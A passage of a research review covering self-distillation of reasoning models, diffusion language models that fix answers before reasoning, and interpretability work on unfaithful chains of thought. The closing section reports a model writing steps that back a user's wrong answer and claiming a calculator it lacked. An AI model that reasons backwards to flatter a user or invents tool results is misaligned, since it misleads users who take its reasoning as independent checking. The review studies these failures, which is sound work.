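| Model | Before training | Imitating written solutions | GRPO | Self-distillation |
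|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50.0 | 50.0 | 51.3 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 48.3 | 49.6 | 49.6 | 50.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28.8 | 28.0 | 30.5 | 30.0 |

The gains are small, and the comparison with the untrained model is biased in favor of all three methods. Zhao and colleagues tested each trained model every 100 steps, up to 1,500, and reported its best score on each test, while the untrained model had only one checkpoint.

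The stronger result is that self-distillation reached accuracy similar to GRPO's on Qwen3-4B with 8 to 12 times fewer generated tokens. It used one response of at most 1,024 tokens per question, while GRPO used eight of up to about 16,000 each. The saving in computing time is smaller, because the teacher also has to process each chain. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a critical review of the method, cites a measurement on Qwen3-8B in which a self-distillation step took 20.6 seconds and a GRPO step took 11.2.

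### Models that cite a solution they never saw

Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Distilled RLVR* that models trained this way begin to refer to a solution that isn't in their prompt. In one chain of thought about a sample mean, the model made up the solution's answer, writing that "the reference solution says 'No', which contradicts my calculation", and started again.

Such references grew steadily more frequent over 100 training steps. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then fell. The gap between teacher and student narrowed briefly and then levelled off near its starting value. When the teacher was a separate model that saw only the question, the gap kept shrinking.

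The student has learned to write like someone with the solution to hand, although counting the references doesn't show whether they affect its answers.

### The part of the loss that no student can remove

To explain why the gap stops shrinking, Yang and colleagues split the loss in two. Take one position in a chain and let D be the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Write T_r(v) for the probability that the teacher gives token v after reading solution r, and S(v) for the student's probability. The student can't see r, so its probabilities are the same whichever solution the teacher has read. The loss, averaged over the possible solutions, is

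loss = average over r of Σ T_r(v) log [T_r(v) / S(v)]

where the sum runs over all tokens v. Now let M(v) be the average of T_r(v) over the solutions. Multiplying and dividing by M(v) inside the logarithm gives

loss = average over r of Σ T_r(v) log [T_r(v) / M(v)] + Σ M(v) log [M(v) / S(v)]

In the second sum, averaging over r turns T_r into M because the logarithm there doesn't involve r. The student can reduce this sum to zero by matching the average teacher. The first sum doesn't contain S, so the student can't change it. It is the mutual information between the next token and the hidden solution, which is how much one learns about the token by reading the solution.

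Suppose 17 × 24 has two reference solutions, used equally often. One starts with 17 × 20 and the other with 20 × 24. Call their first tokens A and B, and suppose the teacher is certain of A after reading the first solution and of B after reading the second. The average teacher gives each token a probability of ½. A student that does the same has a loss of log₂(1 / ½) = 1 bit, whichever solution the teacher has read. A student that prefers A by 0.9 to 0.1 does better when the solution starts with A, but its average loss is

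½ × log₂(1 / 0.9) + ½ × log₂(1 / 0.1) ≈ 1.74 bits

Training can remove the extra 0.74 bits but not the one bit. Both openings lead to 408, so the student has no reasoning error to correct here.

The result depends on the solution being uncertain once the question is known. Most training sets contain one reference solution per question, so the question determines the solution and the mutual information is zero. A large enough student could remove the whole loss by memorising which solution belongs to which question. Yang and colleagues reply that the solution should count as uncertain because the student can neither see it nor work it out from the question. That is reasonable the first time the student is trained on a question, but the bit is irreducible only for a student that hasn't memorised the training set.

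### Can a harmless average do damage?

The mutual information doesn't depend on the student, so it has no effect on the average gradient, the direction in which training changes the model's parameters. On average, training pulls the student only towards the average teacher. But each update uses particular solutions. For one solution r, the gradient is

−Σ M(v) ∇log S(v) − Σ [T_r(v) − M(v)] ∇log S(v)

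where ∇log S(v) is the change in parameters that raises the probability of v fastest. The second sum is specific to r and averages to zero over the solutions. Yang and colleagues argue that it still does harm because training takes one step after another, and the errors don't necessarily cancel along the way. Early on, the first sum is large and the student improves. As the student approaches the average teacher, the first sum shrinks and the second takes over. In their account, the accumulated errors then teach the model links between questions and hidden solutions.

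This doesn't happen in the two-token example. When the student is at 50/50, a solution starting with A pushes it towards A with a strength of 0.5, and a solution starting with B pushes it equally hard towards B. If the student drifts to 60/40 in favour of A by chance, solutions starting with A push with a strength of 0.4 and those starting with B with 0.6, so the next update tends to bring it back. Ordinary training on text has the same kind of noise, since a text shows only one of many reasonable next words at each point, and models learn from it without collapsing.

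The noise becomes harmful if it always points the same way for a given question, as it does when the question always comes with the same solution. The student can then memorise the pairing. But repetition is unlikely to have caused such early damage. In their main experiments, Yang and colleagues used 256 questions per step from a set of about 123,000. If the diagnostic runs did the same, 100 steps covered about a fifth of the set, and accuracy was already falling after about 5,000 questions. The student would instead have to learn general links between types of question and types of solution. This is possible, but their proof doesn't establish it.

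Their formula for the size of the noise is also incomplete because it leaves out the terms in which two tokens' gradients interact. They acknowledge this in the proof but call the result a lower bound, which it isn't in general. For example, if increasing a parameter raises A and B by the same proportion, pushing A up and B down leaves that parameter unchanged, yet the formula gives a positive value.

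A simpler explanation for the made-up references is that they come from the average gradient, the supposedly harmless part. Suppose the teacher assigns a 5% probability to starting a sentence with "The reference solution", whatever that solution contains. The average teacher then also assigns it 5%, and so does the best possible student. The average gradient therefore trains the student directly to produce the phrase, even though the phrase adds nothing to the mutual information because its probability is the same for every solution.

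Yang and colleagues also trained students on only the teacher's most likely token, or on only the student's own most likely token. References to the missing solution increased in both versions, and increased more with the teacher's token. Yang and colleagues had predicted leakage in every version, but a tendency shared by all teachers that see the solution would also produce it.

### Letting the reward set the direction

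In their remedy, RLSD, the teacher no longer determines what to reinforce. The student writes eight responses to a question, and a program marks each one right or wrong. As in GRPO, a response's advantage A is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. A is positive for correct responses and negative for wrong ones, and GRPO applies it equally to every token.

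RLSD adjusts the advantage token by token. For a correct response, the ratio w is T(token) / S(token), and for a wrong one it is the inverse. Values outside the range 0.8 to 1.2 move to the nearest limit, and the token's advantage becomes

A × [(1 − λ) + λ × w]

The setting λ starts at 0.5 and falls to zero over the first 50 steps. Suppose the student gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6. The ratio of 3 becomes 1.2, so the token's advantage is 1.1 in a correct response, where A = 1. In a wrong response, where A = −1, it is −0.9. The teacher can change the size of the reward or penalty, but it can't turn one into the other.

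Hidden information can affect the direction of the model's update, although Yang and colleagues conclude that it cannot. Their conclusion holds for each token separately, but the update is a sum over many tokens, and changing their weights can change the direction of the sum. The student is protected mainly because the teacher has little influence. With these settings, the teacher can change a token's advantage by at most 10%, and after 50 steps it has no effect.

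On five tests of reasoning about images and text, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 51.5 before training, 52.5 after self-distillation, 53.9 after GRPO and 56.2 after RLSD. RLSD's 2.3-point gain over GRPO is surprisingly large for such a small and brief adjustment, so repeated training runs are needed to confirm it. The comparison with self-distillation also changed what the teacher saw, which was only the final answer in RLSD but complete reasoning from a much larger model in self-distillation.

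### Fewer second thoughts

If a teacher that sees the solution has little need to check its work, the harm should be greatest in models that rely on checking. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, tested five "thinking" models, which write long chains with many false starts and corrections. All five did worse after self-distillation with full solutions. The table shows average accuracy on three high-school maths contests: AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025.

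| Model | Before | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.2 | 30.8 | −17% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1 | 53.4 | −10% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5 | 57.8 | −9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Think-2507 | 72.0 | 68.3 | −5% |
| OLMo-7B-Think | 61.2 | 60.4 | −1% |

A control experiment suggests that including the solution in the teacher's prompt hurts the student. Qwen3-1.7B's score rose from 37.2 to 39.2 when Qwen3-8B taught it without seeing solutions, but fell to 35.0 when the same teacher saw them. Both runs capped training chains at 4,096 tokens, so short training chains can't explain the difference.

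The trained models did worse than before mainly when they had room for long chains, with a limit of 32,000 tokens or more. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, they did about as well as before or better. When the teacher had the solution, it also wrote short chains and remained accurate. The student learned to write short chains without having the solution that let the teacher stay accurate.

The token scores show how this could happen. In one chain that reached the right answer, the informed teacher gave the word "but" a much lower probability than the student did, with a log-ratio of −12.7 (zero would mean agreement). After training, the five models used words associated with verification, such as "check", 1.35 times per 1,000 tokens, down from 1.63. Words associated with backtracking fell only from 6.45 to 6.29. Kaur and colleagues say these counts don't prove that fewer corrections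 caused the loss, and the small change in backtracking supports their caution.

These results seem to contradict the gains that Zhao and colleagues found with some of the same models. A mistake that Zhao and colleagues disclosed in their experiment may partly explain the difference. The student's prompt lacked the usual chat format, so its training chains weren't in the model's normal thinking style. When Kaur and colleagues turned thinking off during training but left it on for the test, Qwen3-4B scored 59.0, almost the same as before training.

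*Steering the Teacher* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that these are general habits of an informed teacher. They identified two directions in the model's activations, one linked to citing a reference and one to reconsidering a step. They then shifted the teacher's activations along these directions while it scored the student's chains, with the solution still visible to it. This returned both behaviours in the student to about their original rates and improved accuracy.

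### Solutions to other problems also work

If the teacher's habits matter this much, training may help even when the teacher doesn't see the correct solution. In *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026) replaced the reference solution with a worked solution to a different problem and told the teacher that it was neither a solution nor a hint. Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on the same three contests was 20.4% before training, 31.1% after training with the correct solutions and 41.4% after training with unrelated ones.

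They tried more kinds of context with Qwen3-4B:

| What the teacher saw besides the question | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| (Before training) | 18.7 |
| The correct solution | 23.1 |
| Solutions to other maths problems | 26.1 |
| The same algebra solution every time | 28.5 |
| That algebra solution with an error and a wrong answer | 29.6 |
| Solutions to physics problems | 15.9 |
| Only the correct final answer | 15.3 |
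| A solution to 1 + 1 | 4.3 |
| Nothing | 0.8 |

Giving the teacher a flawed solution to an unrelated problem worked better than giving it the correct solution to the right one. The unrelated solution contained no information about the answer, so it must have helped by changing how the teacher continued a chain. But each row comes from a single training run. In the last row, the teacher saw only the question, so it should have started out almost identical to the student and changed it very little. Training nearly destroyed the model anyway, which suggests that the procedure is unstable and that small differences between the other rows mean little.

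The models in these experiments also had thinking turned off. In this mode, Qwen3-8B solved 28.5% of AIME 2024 problems before any training, while Zhao and colleagues measured 75.2% with thinking on. The best self-distilled student reached only 55.8%, so training may mostly have brought back reasoning the model could already do.

Shrestha and Tessier (2026), in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, tested this idea by splitting the teacher's signal. If N is the teacher's distribution without the solution, then

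log T − log S = (log T − log N) + (log N − log S)

The first bracket is what the solution adds, and the second is what the student could learn from the teacher without it. With a thinking teacher and a non-thinking Qwen3-8B student, the solution made no consistent difference. The student averaged 35.6 on four maths tests before training, 59.4 after training with a teacher that saw the solution, and 60.3 with a teacher that didn't. With a non-thinking teacher, the student averaged 59.5 when the teacher saw the correct solution and 67.6 when it saw a solution to another problem.

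Results varied more among smaller models. With a thinking teacher, the correct solution helped the 4B and 1.7B students on some maths contests, but in science training it didn't help the 4B student and hurt the 1.7B student. The changes in the student's predictions aligned more closely with the second bracket than with the first. But signals built from the wrong problems aligned almost as well, so Shrestha and Tessier conclude that neither this alignment nor the gain in accuracy shows what the student learned from the solution.

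These findings also count against the mutual-information account of the decline. Ichihara and colleagues saw students deteriorate under longer training even when the teacher was given an unrelated solution and so had no target solution to leak. The findings are compatible with the losses in thinking models, because a context that makes a terse model show more of its working may make a model that already explores at length write less. Training thinking models against teachers given unrelated solutions would show whether the harm depends on the teacher seeing the correct one.

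### What the teacher should see

In their review, Robert and Qader treat it as settled that giving the teacher extra information helps only if the student can reconstruct that information at test time. Their example is a self-driving experiment in which a teacher given the exact positions of everything on the road trains a student that has only a camera. This works because the student can recover the positions from the image. By this rule, hints and plans are safer than complete solutions, and a bare final answer is the riskiest.

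The evidence for this order is mixed. As the review acknowledges, Kaur and colleagues found that thinking models lost less when the teacher saw only the final answer than when it saw the full solution. Unrelated solutions are even harder to fit in, because a student can't reconstruct them but may still benefit from them. The rule works better if it covers only the information that changes the teacher's scores, rather than everything in the teacher's prompt. That matches the July experiment with Qwen3-8B, where showing the writer an answer did little harm unless the prompt also asked for reasoning towards it.

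Robert and Qader also warn that a model can become more consistent, raising its average accuracy, while solving fewer problems overall. They cite a test in which self-distillation raised Qwen3-8B's success on a single attempt from 71.9% to 73.4%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 83.6% to 78.5%. They add that even random training signals can raise the scores of Qwen models, the family used for nearly all of these results.

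*What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) later compared giving the teacher a full solution, a named strategy, a general way of framing the problem, a problem category or only the answer. The best choice varied with the task and the student's size. The initial gap between teacher and student didn't predict which would work best.

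## Diffusion language models that fix the answer before the reasoning

An answer can also shape a model's reasoning when nobody has shown the model that answer. A diffusion language model doesn't have to write from left to right, so it can settle the last line of a response first and fill in the steps above it afterwards. The decoder, the program that chooses which predicted tokens to keep, can log when each token became fixed, which lets researchers compare the order of writing with the order on the page.

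### Filling in blanks

Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, describe LLaDA, an eight-billion-parameter model of this kind. In training, a program hides a random share of the tokens in a text, and the model learns to predict the hidden tokens from the visible ones. To answer a question, it works as follows:

1. Place a fixed number of blanks, called the canvas, after the question.
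2. Predict a token for every blank at once, with a probability for each prediction.
3. Keep the most confident predictions and turn the rest back into blanks.
4. Repeat with the kept tokens in view until no blanks remain.

A block-wise version divides the canvas into blocks and completes each one before starting the next.

Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Answer First, Reason Later*, call a token committed once it is visible and the decoder never blanks it again. From then on, the model reads it when predicting every remaining token, including those further up the page. If the model commits its answer y before its chain z, the probability of the response to question x is

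P(y | x) × P(z | x, y)

If it commits the chain first, the probability is

P(z | x) × P(y | x, z)

The factor P(z | x, y) again describes reasoning written with the answer already known, but here the model produced that answer itself, so the answer may be wrong.

If the model's probabilities were exact, the two products would be equal and the order wouldn't matter. But P(y | x) is hard to estimate accurately for a multi-step problem, because the model has to find the answer without written steps to build on.

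Diffusion language models can also fix intermediate results before the numbers they depend on. In an example from *Pitfalls of Dependency-Ready Decoding for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Berrayana, Malon and colleagues, 2026), a shopper buys three pairs each of shorts at $16.50, trousers at $22.50 and shoes at $42. When the decoder committed the most confident predictions first, the model filled in the products before the numbers it was multiplying. It wrote 49 instead of 49.50 and 67 instead of 67.50, and reached a total of $242. When the decoder held back each result until its inputs were in place, the same model got both products right and reached the correct total, $243.

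### How often the answer comes first

Yeom and colleagues count a response as answer-first if the model finalizes the answer before it has finalized half of the reasoning tokens printed above it.

They gave LLaDA-8B 1,069 GSM8K questions and had it fill in 512 blank tokens for each response, one per step. One prompt specified only how to state the final answer, and the other added "Let's think step by step". The model nearly always wrote out reasoning with either prompt, but the added sentence raised the share of responses in which it fixed the answer before the reasoning from 15.9% to 24.5%.

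They also tested a restricted decoder that could commit tokens only within the 16 positions starting at the leftmost blank. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Prompt | Commit anywhere | Commit near the leftmost blank |
|---|---|---|
| Answer format only | 76.9 | 82.5 |
| With "Let's think step by step" | 74.3 | 83.2 |

The restriction helped with both prompts, and by 3.3 points more with the step-by-step instruction. In an earlier run on 247 questions, this difference was 7.7 points, but the 3.3-point figure is more reliable because it comes from a larger sample.

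With the format-only prompt, the restriction corrected 59.5% of the answer-first errors and 16.4% of the other errors. Answer order may not fully explain this difference, because answer-first responses may differ in other ways that make their errors easier to correct.

On MATH-500, with the same canvas, LLaDA-8B fixed the answer first in 73.9% of responses. It typically fixed the answer 23% of the way through the process and the median reasoning token halfway through. The next table shows how much of the reasoning each model typically wrote after the answer, and how many points of accuracy the restriction added. LLaDA-1.5 is LLaDA with further training on preferences. Dream-7B is a left-to-right model that its developers converted to diffusion.

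| Model | Canvas | Reasoning written after the answer | Gain from the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 256 | 80% | 9.3 |
| LLaDA-8B | 512 | 77% | 8.1 |
| LLaDA-8B | 768 | 46% | 1.2 |
| LLaDA-8B | 1,024 | 2% | 0.4 |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 256 | 84% | 13.0 |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 512 | 80% | 6.9 |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 1,024 | 6% | 4.9 |
| Dream-7B | 256 | 2% | 3.2 |
| Dream-7B | 512 | 2% | 2.4 |
| Dream-7B | 1,024 | 1% | 5.3 |

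The restriction helped the two LLaDA models most when space was short. Without it, on the two smaller canvases, they used only 15% to 22% of the space for reasoning before the answer and most of the rest to justify a conclusion they could no longer change. With it, they used nearly the whole canvas for reasoning before the answer. LLaDA-8B scored 29.6% on 256 blanks with the restriction, compared with 27.5% on 512 blanks without it.

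Dream-7B doesn't fit this explanation, since it wrote almost nothing after the answer on any canvas and still gained a little. Its largest gain comes mostly from 54 unrestricted responses that filled the canvas and were all wrong. Without those responses, its gains are between 1.0 and 2.3 points, and none is clearly different from zero.

Yeom and colleagues varied the width of the permitted window for LLaDA-8B from 1 to 128 positions. Accuracy was higher at every width than with the unrestricted decoder, but it did not rise steadily as the answer moved later.

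### Delaying only the answer

The restricted decoder affects the timing of every token the model commits, not just the answer. To isolate the answer's timing, Yeom and colleagues turned 640 GSM8K questions into multiple-choice questions with four options. The wrong options were answers to other questions, similar in size to the right one. The canvas contained 280 blanks for reasoning, then the words "Final answer:" and one blank for the letter.

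They first let each model fill the canvas freely and recorded when it committed each token. They then ran each question twice more. In one run, they prevented the decoder from committing the answer until step 140, about halfway through. In the other, they held back one reasoning token until the same step, choosing the token that the model had originally committed closest in time to the answer, typically one step apart.

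| Model | No delay | Reasoning token delayed | Answer delayed | Answer delay minus reasoning delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 86.7 | 87.5 | 90.0 | 2.5 |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 87.5 | 88.4 | 90.6 | 2.2 |
| Dream-7B | 55.3 | 55.8 | 69.7 | 13.9 |

This supports a causal claim because the researchers imposed the delay instead of sorting responses by what the model happened to do. Each question serves as its own comparison, the two delays are equally long, and the delay gives the model no information about the correct letter. The reasoning delay displaced more of the decoder's choices than the answer delay did but barely changed accuracy, so disturbing the order at just any early position is not enough to produce the effect.

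The experiment doesn't show why the extra time helped. The model may have used the reasoning it wrote before step 140, or it may have benefited from having more visible tokens of any kind. Filling those positions with meaningless text would help separate the two explanations. The answer may also be an unusually influential token, and the control matched the reasoning token to it for timing but not for influence.

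The reserved slot also made the models commit to their answers unusually early. LLaDA-8B typically fixed the answer letter 2% of the way through, compared with 23% on MATH-500 when it wrote freely. For Dream-7B the figures were 0.7% and 42%. The gains therefore apply to formats with a marked answer slot and can't be extended to ordinary responses. Dream's large gain also doesn't show that it is the most prone of the three models to answering too early, because its accuracy was much lower to begin with, for reasons Yeom and colleagues could not explain.

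In the undelayed runs, LLaDA-8B chose the right letter 86.7% of the time, although it had usually fixed its choice within about six of the 281 steps. Always choosing the most common letter would have scored 26.7%. For most questions, then, the model found the answer with almost no written reasoning and wrote nearly all of the chain afterwards. Such a chain may be valid and checkable, but the model did not rely on it to choose the answer.

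### Why moving the answer to the top does little harm

Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out of Order*, viewed these models more favourably. They asked models to put the answer either above or below the reasoning, and call a model order-robust if its accuracy stays about the same. A left-to-right model can't be order-robust, because it has to write an answer at the top before it writes any reasoning. On GSM8K, LLaDA scored about 55% with either layout, while Qwen2.5-7B, a left-to-right model, fell to about 23% with the answer on top. Dream was in between.

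They attribute this to the decoder keeping its most confident predictions first, so that it leaves a difficult answer blank while it fills in easier text, wherever the answer is on the page. They tested this with 1,000 questions that hide a few numbers in a long passage and ask for the result of a formula. When the answer was at the top of the page, LLaDA completed it on average by step 10 of 256 for X + Y + Z, by step 63 for (X + Y) × Z and by step 203 for (X − Y × Z) × W. A decoder that always filled the leftmost blank completed the answer by about step 13 for all three formulas.

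The longest delay did not produce correct answers, as LLaDA solved only one of the 109 questions with the hardest formula. The comparison of decoding rules also suggests that late commitment is only part of the explanation:

| Model and rule | Answer below the reasoning | Answer above the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.8 | 29.4 |
| LLaDA, leftmost blank first | 64.0 | 47.2 |
| LLaDA, random order | 60.1 | 51.1 |
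| LLaDA, most confident first | 69.0 | 57.3 |

When the answer was placed before the reasoning, LLaDA scored ten points higher filling in its most confident tokens first than filling the leftmost blank first. The leftmost rule forces LLaDA to commit to the answer before writing any reasoning, yet it still kept about three quarters of its accuracy, while Qwen kept about a third. LLaDA may work out some of the reasoning internally for positions that are still blank. It also benefits less than Qwen from writing the reasoning first, so it loses less accuracy when the answer comes first.

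Both sets of results can hold because they measure different things. Yu and colleagues changed the answer's position in the output and found that accuracy changed little. Yeom and colleagues kept the answer at the end and found that the model often fixed it early anyway. If a model generates its most confident tokens first, a confident answer can come first in either layout, so the model can be robust to layout and still fix its answer too soon.

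An uncertain answer can settle later than an easy one and still arrive before its own reasoning, because harder problems also need more reasoning, which takes longer to settle. On MATH-500, Yu and colleagues found that answers to the easiest problems were complete by step 49 of 256 and answers to the hardest by step 72, still in the first third of the process. Yeom and colleagues found that the share of answer-first responses rose from 36.4% at the easiest level of MATH-500 to 92.2% at the hardest.

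Yu and colleagues found that with the formula X + Y − Z, getting the answer seemed about as easy for the model as finding the three numbers, so it often fixed the answer too early and accuracy stalled at about 55%. A single-letter answer in a reserved slot may be a similar case.

The two papers' findings differ more on canvas length. Yu and colleagues found that a 256-token canvas made premature answers worse than a 64-token one, whereas LLaDA's early answers on MATH-500 became less of a problem as the canvas grew. The tasks may explain the difference, since 64 tokens are easily enough for a short sum but not for a competition problem, but neither paper tests this.

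### Fixed in the text and settled inside the model

Yeom and colleagues stress that commitment order, the order in which tokens become final, doesn't show when the network computed them. At every step the model predicts a token for every blank, but the decoder discards most of these predictions, so an answer can appear among them long before the decoder keeps it.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding*, examined these discarded predictions for GSM8K questions that LLaDA eventually got right. In 24.2% of cases, the correct answer had been the top prediction by the halfway point. Adding the word "Answer:" to mark where the answer would go raised this to 75.8%. These figures record the first time the correct answer was the top prediction, which could still change afterwards.

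The log can also make an answer look earlier than it was. *Reliable Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows a single pass through the network that produced all of "1300 + 130 = 1430". If the decoder then commits the 1430 first, the log will show the result before its inputs, although the model predicted them together.

The log therefore shows only that text the model committed after the answer can't have changed the answer. The model may still have done the same reasoning internally beforehand, which is also possible in left-to-right models.

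### Drifting back to left-to-right order

Diffusion models often fill most of the page from left to right even when they are free not to. Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Why Diffusion Language Models Struggle with Truly Parallel (Non-Autoregressive) Decoding?*, measure this as

left-to-right score = (steps that commit the leftmost blank) / (all steps)

Dream scored 0.92 when it generated its most confident predictions first, and LLaDA scored 0.73 when it did the same in blocks. Generating in random order brought the score close to zero, but accuracy on maths collapsed.

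They attribute the drift largely to training data. To measure how much each part s of a text depends on the parts before it, they used a separate left-to-right model:

sequential dependence = average of [log P(s | x, earlier parts) − log P(s | x)]

The value was high for ordinary web text and for long chains of thought, and in the chains it rose towards the end. Further training on such chains raised LLaDA's left-to-right score from 0.73 to 0.81 and Dream's from 0.92 to 0.93. The data may not be the only cause, though, because a sum depends on the numbers in it regardless of the training data. Any model that calculates step by step would therefore tend to work out the numbers before their sum.

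A model can get a high score and still write its answer before the reasoning. The score covers every token, and the answer is only a few of them, so the score can stay high if the model fills in the answer on the last line early and writes almost everything else from left to right.

As a remedy, Li and colleagues trained models on several independent solutions side by side, followed by a summary, and had the decoder work on all the solutions at once. When Dream committed four tokens per step, this method raised its GSM8K accuracy to 60.9%, compared with 46.5% after training on ordinary long chains. The summaries in the training data always gave the correct answer, even when one of the solutions was wrong. Each solution is still a chain of dependent steps, so the method reduces dependence between solutions more than within them.

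*The Flexibility Trap* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that diffusion models free to generate tokens in any order tend to skip words such as "Therefore" and "Since" and fill them in only after writing the text that follows. The word then has to fit a conclusion the model has already written, instead of helping to determine it. On a single attempt, free order often did as well as left-to-right order or better. But over 1,024 attempts at each HumanEval programming problem, LLaDA solved 21.3% of the problems only when generating left to right and 0.6% only when generating in free order.

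The best order depends on the task. Berrayana and colleagues compared the two rules on GSM8K and on 9 × 9 Sudoku, scored by the percentage of cells filled in correctly.

| Model and rule | GSM8K | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, left to right | 77.0 | 21.7 |
| LLaDA, most confident first | 63.8 | 39.6 |
| Dream, left to right | 81.1 | 49.4 |
| Dream, most confident first | 80.6 | 70.1 |

These figures come from decoders that can't place end-of-text markers too early. Without that safeguard, Dream's GSM8K score with confidence-based decoding drops from 80.6% to 37.8%, because the model fills the end of the canvas with markers and leaves little room for reasoning. Some earlier comparisons lacked the safeguard, which made confidence-based decoding look worse than it is. Yeom and colleagues used a similar safeguard in their main experiments.

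On code, Yeom and colleagues found no measurable benefit from committing tokens near the leftmost blank, perhaps because a program has no separate answer to commit to too early. *Cord* (2026) reports a consistent result, in which revealing the opening lines of a correct solution in advance helped most on GSM8K, while scattered structural tokens helped more on programming problems.

A better rule would commit each token only once the tokens it depends on are in place. He et al. found that holding back the answer until everything else was complete raised accuracy from 57.0% to 62.3%, and also requiring inputs to come before intermediate results raised it to 72.0%. Most of the gain came from the order of the steps within the chain. Applying the rule requires information about which numbers are inputs, which a general-purpose decoder doesn't have. One published decoder is designed to infer this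 from the model's attention, but Berrayana et al. found that it mostly decodes left to right, even on Sudoku.

They also give a condition under which a commitment is safe. For one blank, let m be the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens. Reveal the correct token at each other blank in turn, measure how far the prediction shifts (as a Kullback–Leibler divergence), and call the largest shift μ. If

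m > √(2μ)

then no single reveal can change the most likely token. With μ = 0.02, for example, a gap of more than 0.2 is enough. The test requires the correct solution, so it can evaluate a decoder but can't guide one. On Sudoku with Dream, one reveal could overturn 40.5% of the tokens committed from left to right, and 23.9% of those committed by largest gap first.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Dream and early versions of LLaDA. Berrayana and colleagues note that LLaDA 2.0 relies on decoding in blocks, which limits how far ahead it can write tokens, and that versions 2.1 and 2.2 can revise tokens they have already written. An early answer is less of a problem if the model can still change it in light of later reasoning, but the experiments on whether models settle the answer before the reasoning have not yet included these versions.

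## Models that work backwards from a suggested answer

Unlike a diffusion model, a left-to-right model can't write its last line first, but a user can supply that line in the prompt. People do this whenever they ask a model to check an answer they already have. The suggested answer becomes part of the prefix, and the model may write steps that lead to it instead of testing it. The user then mistakes those steps for independent confirmation.

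### A cosine that fits the suggestion

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a case of this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The user asked for floor(5 × cos(23423)), where floor means rounding down to a whole number, and added that they had got 4 by hand. In condensed form, the model wrote:

1. cos(23423) is between −1 and 1.
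2. Multiplying it by 5 gives a number between −5 and 5.
3. floor means rounding down.
4. cos(23423) ≈ 0.8
5. 5 × cos(23423) ≈ 4
6. floor(4) = 4

It concluded that the user was right. But cos(23423) is about 0.755, and five times that is about 3.78, so the correct answer is 3. The model can't calculate this cosine directly, so it must have got the 0.8 some other way.

The trace indicates that the model worked backwards from the 4 in the user's message. It had already written that it would multiply by 5, so it divided 4 by 5 and presented the result, 0.8, as the cosine. By coincidence, 0.8 is also the true value rounded to one decimal place, so even a reader who checked step 4 with a calculator might accept it.

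Lindsey and colleagues then changed the suggested answer. They also gave the model the same suggestions with an easier problem, floor(5 × √0.64), whose answer is 4.

| User's suggestion | Value the model wrote for cos(23423) | Its answer to the cosine problem | Its answer to the square-root problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 4 | 4 |

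The cosine the model writes is always one fifth of the user's suggested answer. In the third row, the final answer happens to be correct, so a filter for correct answers would keep the chain even though its cosine is wrong and came from the user's suggestion.

On the square-root problem, the model took the root of 64 and wrote 0.8 whatever answer the user suggested. With two of the wrong suggestions, it wrote that its original calculation had been incorrect, but then settled on 4 again.

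The model did no better on the cosine when the prompt suggested no answer. It wrote that a calculator gave −0.8939 and answered −5, although it had no calculator. Lindsey and colleagues found no sign of a real calculation in the trace. They call this bullshitting, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making claims without caring whether they are true. Keeping the answer out of the prompt prevents a model from reasoning towards it, but doesn't enable the model to do a calculation it can't otherwise do.

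### How far to trust the trace

A model's neurons are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to many unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for them, made of 30 million units called features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as the number 4 or division by 5, and researchers label them by reading the texts that activate them. A trace then works as follows:

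1. Run the prompt through the substitute, adding a correction wherever its output differs from the real model's. Hold the attention patterns, which control how information moves between tokens, at the values they had in the real model.
2. Calculate how strongly each active feature raises or lowers the others and the next token.
3. Remove the weak connections and group features with similar meanings by hand. The result is a diagram of the likely route from prompt to token.
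4. Return to the real model, suppress one group at a time and check whether the output changes as the diagram predicts.

In the cosine example, the token of interest is the digit after "0." in step 4. The unaltered model gave 8 a probability of 67%. The researchers suppressed five groups in turn, including those for the user's 4 and for dividing by 5, by setting each to minus five times its normal strength. Each time, 8 stopped being the most likely digit. In three of the five cases, 4 replaced it, with a probability of 80% to 97%, as one would expect if the model still had the suggestion but no longer divided it.

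Suppression this strong puts the model in a state it would never reach by itself, so the tests show that these groups matter but not how much each normally contributes. The evidence from changing the suggestion doesn't depend on the tracing method, because the values 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 would point to division by 5 even if nobody had looked inside the model.

The method has other limits. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published examples that succeeded. Because the traces hold attention fixed, they can't explain why the model turned to the suggestion. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that a prompt of only tens of words takes a few hours of human effort to understand, while modern chains of thought run to thousands of words. Lindsey and colleagues also began with a clear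 guess about what they would find. They warn that finding nothing wrong with a model would be only weak evidence that it was safe.

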